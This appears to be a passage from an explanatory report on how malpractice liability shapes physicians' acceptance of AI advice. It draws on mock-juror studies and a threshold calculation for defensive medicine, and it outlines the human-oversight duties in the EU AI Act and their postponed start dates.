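A physician may also accept advice because she fears a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on November 23 that mock jurors judge radiologists more harshly for missing something an AI system found. The finding comes from an experiment that *NEJM AI* published in June 2025.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI system had been involved, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes.

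| Missed brain bleed | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the chest case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI system had found the cancer. Error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the system. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks people tend to assume AI is always right.

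Participants read short summaries and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate. The experiment shows how people assign blame once a patient has been harmed and the AI system has proved right, but not how often patients sue. Physicians who correctly reject a false alarm don't appear in such cases, because nobody has been harmed.

This creates an incentive to follow up every AI finding. In the earlier example, the physician scanned for a clot when the chance was above 5%, because the benefit of a needed scan was 19 times the harm of an unnecessary one. If she also counts her own legal risk from a missed clot as 30 times that harm, her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 19 + 30), or 2%. She will then scan patients whose risk is between 2% and 5%, even though scanning them does more harm than good on average. Bernstein calls this "defensive medicine".

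Recording a first judgement before seeing the AI result may reduce the legal risk. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI system had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI result, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. The experiment can't show whether jurors cared about the order or the extra look. Hospitals should also get legal advice on who could obtain such records in a lawsuit.

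The penalty may depend on what the system recommends. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. Each person read one version and rated the decision's reasonableness from 1 to 7. These are the US averages:

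| AI recommendation | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Non-standard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Rejecting the advice made the decision seem less reasonable only when the system had recommended the standard dose. A doctor who rejected that advice also departed from standard care, so the lower rating may not be a penalty for disagreeing with AI. Yet US participants rated a non-standard dose as more reasonable when the system had recommended it (5.16) than when it had not (4.74). German physicians, who may serve as court experts, showed a similar pattern. AI advice may therefore give a doctor some legal protection, whether or not the advice is good.

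In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, as Bettelheim reports. This protection could make physicians less afraid to disagree with an AI system, but it could also make them less careful about accepting its output. In Liu and Wu's trial, telling physicians they were fully responsible did not measurably change their accuracy, so the effect of changing liability is hard to predict.

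### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

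These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, including software that prioritizes firefighter dispatch. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A smoke detector that leaves dispatch decisions to people, or software that only counts infections for reporting, may fall outside both groups.

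Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since altered ChatGPT suggestions misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI. To find out whether its oversight works, a hospital should therefore check how often staff accept wrong outputs rather than rely on training attendance.
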